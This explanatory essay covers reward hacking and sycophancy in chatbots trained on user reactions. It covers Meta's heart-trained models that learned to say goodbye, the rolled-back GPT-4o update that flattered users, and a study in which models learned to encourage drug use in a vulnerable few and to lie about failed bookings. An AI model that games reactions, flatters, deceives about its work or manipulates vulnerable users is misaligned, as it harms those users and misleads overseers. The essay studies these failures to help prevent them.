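*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on heart reactions. Users can press and hold a response to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely related to whether people kept using the chatbot. If a new user's share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But this is a correlation between users, and people who already like the chatbot may both click hearts and return, so more hearts wouldn't necessarily make anyone return.

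The team trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart from the user, using a million responses, a tenth of which had one. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, although most satisfied users probably didn't leave one. The reward model scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the scoring model could predict how users would react to a version of the chatbot overall. They had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta tried that version on live users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful for comparing candidates.

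They then trained three policies, using a separate reward model for each of helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the three policies, and each policy answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
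| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Allowing for error, the researchers estimate a rise of 19% to 37% for the aggressive model and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because one person may have sent many of the prompts.

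Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one, but only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, not percentage changes. If the aggressive model scored 0.25 lower than the baseline on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that raters would prefer the baseline's answer 56% of the time. The same calculation gives 52% for the moderate model.

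The researchers also read the responses. Training on hearts had made the tone bubblier, with more exclamation marks, but had barely changed the length. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, the baseline asked how they were, while the moderate model said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive model repeatedly said goodbye.

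### Why a good predictor can be a poor target

The reward model still predicted hearts fairly well after the policy had trained on it. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate model and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts actually rose by 10% and 28%. The main problem was therefore that hearts measured too little of what Meta wanted, not that the reward model had stopped predicting them.

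People often gave a heart as they left a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In ordinary use, a warm goodbye may follow a useful conversation, but a policy can earn some of the reward by producing a warm goodbye even when the conversation wasn't useful.

The extra "bye" messages explain only a little of the increase, though. If they received hearts at twice the normal rate, they would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone or closing remarks without that word. A developer who noticed the odd farewells and penalised the word "bye" would leave most of the effect in place.

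The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style. The team couldn't have detected this weakness from the reward model's success on the ten earlier versions. Suppose each new version of a chatbot is both friendlier and more accurate than the last. A reward model that detects only friendliness will rank the versions correctly, but training on it can increase friendliness without improving accuracy. Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions directly on hearts, so the test didn't measure the effect of doing so.

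Manual assessment before training could have found some of these problems. Assessors could read a sample of responses with and without hearts and record what distinguishes them. When Meta's researchers reviewed their data, they found that users tended to give hearts to encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers they believed were correct. The reward model also gave lower scores to proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

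To address the farewells, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response's helpfulness score is high. With a weighted mixture, a large enough gain in hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness, and a minimum helpfulness score would prevent this. They leave the idea for later work.

### Using reactions only to rank candidates

Another Meta team decided against using reactions as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained raters' choices of the more engaging response supplied the main reward. The team also built models to predict users' hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether they continued the conversation within ten minutes. It found four biases in these signals:

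- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the answer that followed, so the reward favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups clustered at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could do well just by recognising the use.
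- The reward models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The team therefore used only two signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, as extra scores for ranking candidate responses. The chatbot writes several candidates, and the scores help to pick the best one, which becomes a training example. This removes much of the last two biases, because all the candidates answer the same user at the same point in a conversation. It doesn't remove the bias towards long answers or friendly endings.

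Ranking still trains the policy on user signals, but less directly. The heart study also selected the best of four candidates, but it did so for roughly 10,000 steps. CharacterFlywheel's protection comes from giving raters' preferences more influence and limiting how far each version is optimized for a high score.

The team learned to set such a limit from its twelfth version. The reward model preferred this version to the previous one 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. When Meta tested the version on live users, one measure of engagement rose by only 0.05% and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a wide gap between the two win rates, or any win rate above 65%, as a warning. Other developers should make the same comparison but set their own limit, because this one is based on eight public versions with one clear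 failure.

Correcting the reward model may not be enough either, so it doesn't replace checking new responses. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, yet the policy's average rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages.

CharacterFlywheel measures success largely by engagement. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, but this doesn't show whether people were better off for chatting more.

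### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

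Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, likewise infers that the thumbs reward was too easy to exploit. None of these accounts reports retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so they can't show how much each change contributed. Meta, by contrast, could attribute its models' farewells to training on hearts because its three models differed only in the weight on hearts.

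The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. It did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back daily.

The warning came from people who had talked to the model at length. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. But if the team had already identified sycophancy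 as a problem, OpenAI had enough information to design a test for it.

OpenAI released the update because its results with users were favourable. Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, began a full rollback on Monday and finished it about 24 hours later. The rollback was only a partial remedy, because it restored the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was among the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic.

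In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to let more users test models before release. That alone might not have helped, because the users who tested this model liked it. OpenAI's later account described more relevant changes. The company added tests for sycophancy to its release process, gave hands-on testing more weight, and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even when tests with users look good.

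Lambert points out that deciding whether to release a model is difficult in practice. New models often feel odd, testers can't always explain why, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. If every vague concern stopped a release, developers would release very little. They need a quick way to turn these concerns into questions that assessors can answer.

### What assessors would have had to measure

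User ratings of answer quality would probably not have revealed the fault. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in imagined situations and in live conversations.

Users can also give lower ratings to help that improves their work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote short professional briefs with an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant first offered controls for setting goals and dividing up the task. That group wrote better briefs, according to both an automatic judge and people who rated a subset, but found the AI less helpful and felt less in control. A developer who trained on that group's ratings of the AI could have removed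 the controls that improved their briefs.

Many users are right, so counting how often a model agrees with them isn't enough. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore measures inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. An automatic grader first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested or impossible to check. It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time, and it did about as well on 99 further examples.

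*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a common explanation of sycophancy, which is that a reward model can learn to score agreement highly and the policy then exploits this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the grader to test this explanation and found only a weak preference for agreement in three public datasets. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right.

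But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. The difference between the two datasets fits this idea, though they also differ in many other ways. If Schulman is right, training on thumbs and hearts is especially risky, because they nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

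For the GPT-4o update, assessors could have compared the old and new models blind on the same prompts, with false claims, weak plans, angry accusations and risky impulses among them. They would have recorded whether each response identified the main problem, whether any praise was justified and whether it encouraged the user to act. They would also have needed prompts in which the user was right, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would pass.

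Assessors need prompts that target the fault. Suppose the old model agrees inappropriately with 10% of mistaken claims and the new one with 20%. With 200 prompts containing such claims, the margin of error on this 10-point difference is about 7 points, so assessors would probably detect it. But if only 5% of ordinary prompts contain a mistaken claim, a random sample of 200 would include about ten, and the two models would typically differ on one of them.

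Assessors should also see responses written with memory switched on. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A test with no information about the user would have missed that increase.

Replacing users with an automatic judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same researchers trained a small model on scores from judges instructed to either emphasise or suppress values such as empathy and supportiveness. They had picked values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Emphasising these values led to about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them.

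### When only a few users are at risk

An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with small models and simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage it, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

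Standard benchmarks showed no increase in sycophancy or toxicity in this case. Mixing safety data into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Filtering out bad conversations with an automatic judge worked better in some settings but backfired in another, where a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking instead.

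The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward harmful answers, so the study can't show how often this happens in a product. Tests from 2026 show that newer models also agree more with users when given information about them. But those tests compared the same models with and without a user profile, so they don't show that training on reactions teaches a model to single out vulnerable people.

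A random sample of users includes few people from small groups. A sample of 200 would include about four from a group that makes up 2% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a random sample of 4,000 would include only about three of them. Assessors need separate test conversations for such groups, preferably written with clinicians' help.

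Some users also have a lasting preference for a warmer model. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and some protested that its replacement was cold, according to Fortune (2026). A developer can offer these users a warmer tone, but still has to check that it doesn't make the model agree with false claims more often.

### A release checklist

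The developer should set the limits before seeing any results. Suppose inappropriate agreement must not rise by more than 3 percentage points. Assessors compare the old and new models on 200 prompts and find no overall change, but their verdicts on the two models differ for 8% of the prompts. The margin of error is then about 4 points, so a rise of more than 3 points remains possible and the model hasn't yet passed. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 340 prompts.

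| Stage | Comparison to run | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Responses with and without positive reactions | Reactions mainly reward farewells, flattery or one type of use |
| Before training | Pairs of responses that differ only in accuracy | The reward model doesn't prefer the accurate response |
| During training | Fresh responses from the current and starting policies, including the highest-scoring ones | Assessors find a new habit, such as stock phrases or fewer useful questions |
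| During training | Reward-model win rates on two separate sources of prompts | One rises sharply while the other falls |
| Before release | Versions trained with and without the reaction reward | The reaction reward makes responses less accurate or safe |
| Before release | Old and new models on mistaken and correct claims, with memory on and off | Inappropriate agreement or unjustified contradiction exceeds its limit |
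| Before release | Old and new models in conversations with vulnerable users | The new model introduces a serious harm, even if it is rare |
| Limited release | Users' reactions beside blind manual assessment of the same models | Reactions improve but serious faults increase |
| After release | New complaints and a fresh random sample | Assessors confirm a serious fault, in which case the developer restores a version that passed |

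If an update combines several changes, the developer should also train versions that each leave out one change. For five changes, this takes five extra training runs, while testing every combination would take 32 versions in total. If full runs are too expensive, smaller ones can at least show which change to investigate first.

When metrics conflict with assessors' judgements, the decision to release the model should depend on what the assessors found. If they dislike the new model's emojis or cheerful tone, users' preferences should usually decide, because the assessors' dislike is also a matter of taste. If the model endorses false claims or encourages dangerous behaviour, more thumbs-ups don't justify releasing it, since the users who gave them may not have noticed the fault or may have liked it.

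If assessors raise a vague concern, the release should be paused long enough to test it. Those assessors describe the suspected fault and supply examples, and other assessors then test for it blind. If two assessors spend ten minutes each on every response, eight people could compare two models on 200 prompts in a little over two working days, which is less time than OpenAI took to release its update and roll it back.

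One named person should make the final decision, and that person's targets shouldn't depend on how much people use the product. In its account, OpenAI commits to weighing testers' judgement against its metrics but doesn't say who will do this. Anyone who overrules the assessors should record which evidence answers their specific concern. A favourable test with users counts as such evidence only if it measured the fault the assessors reported.
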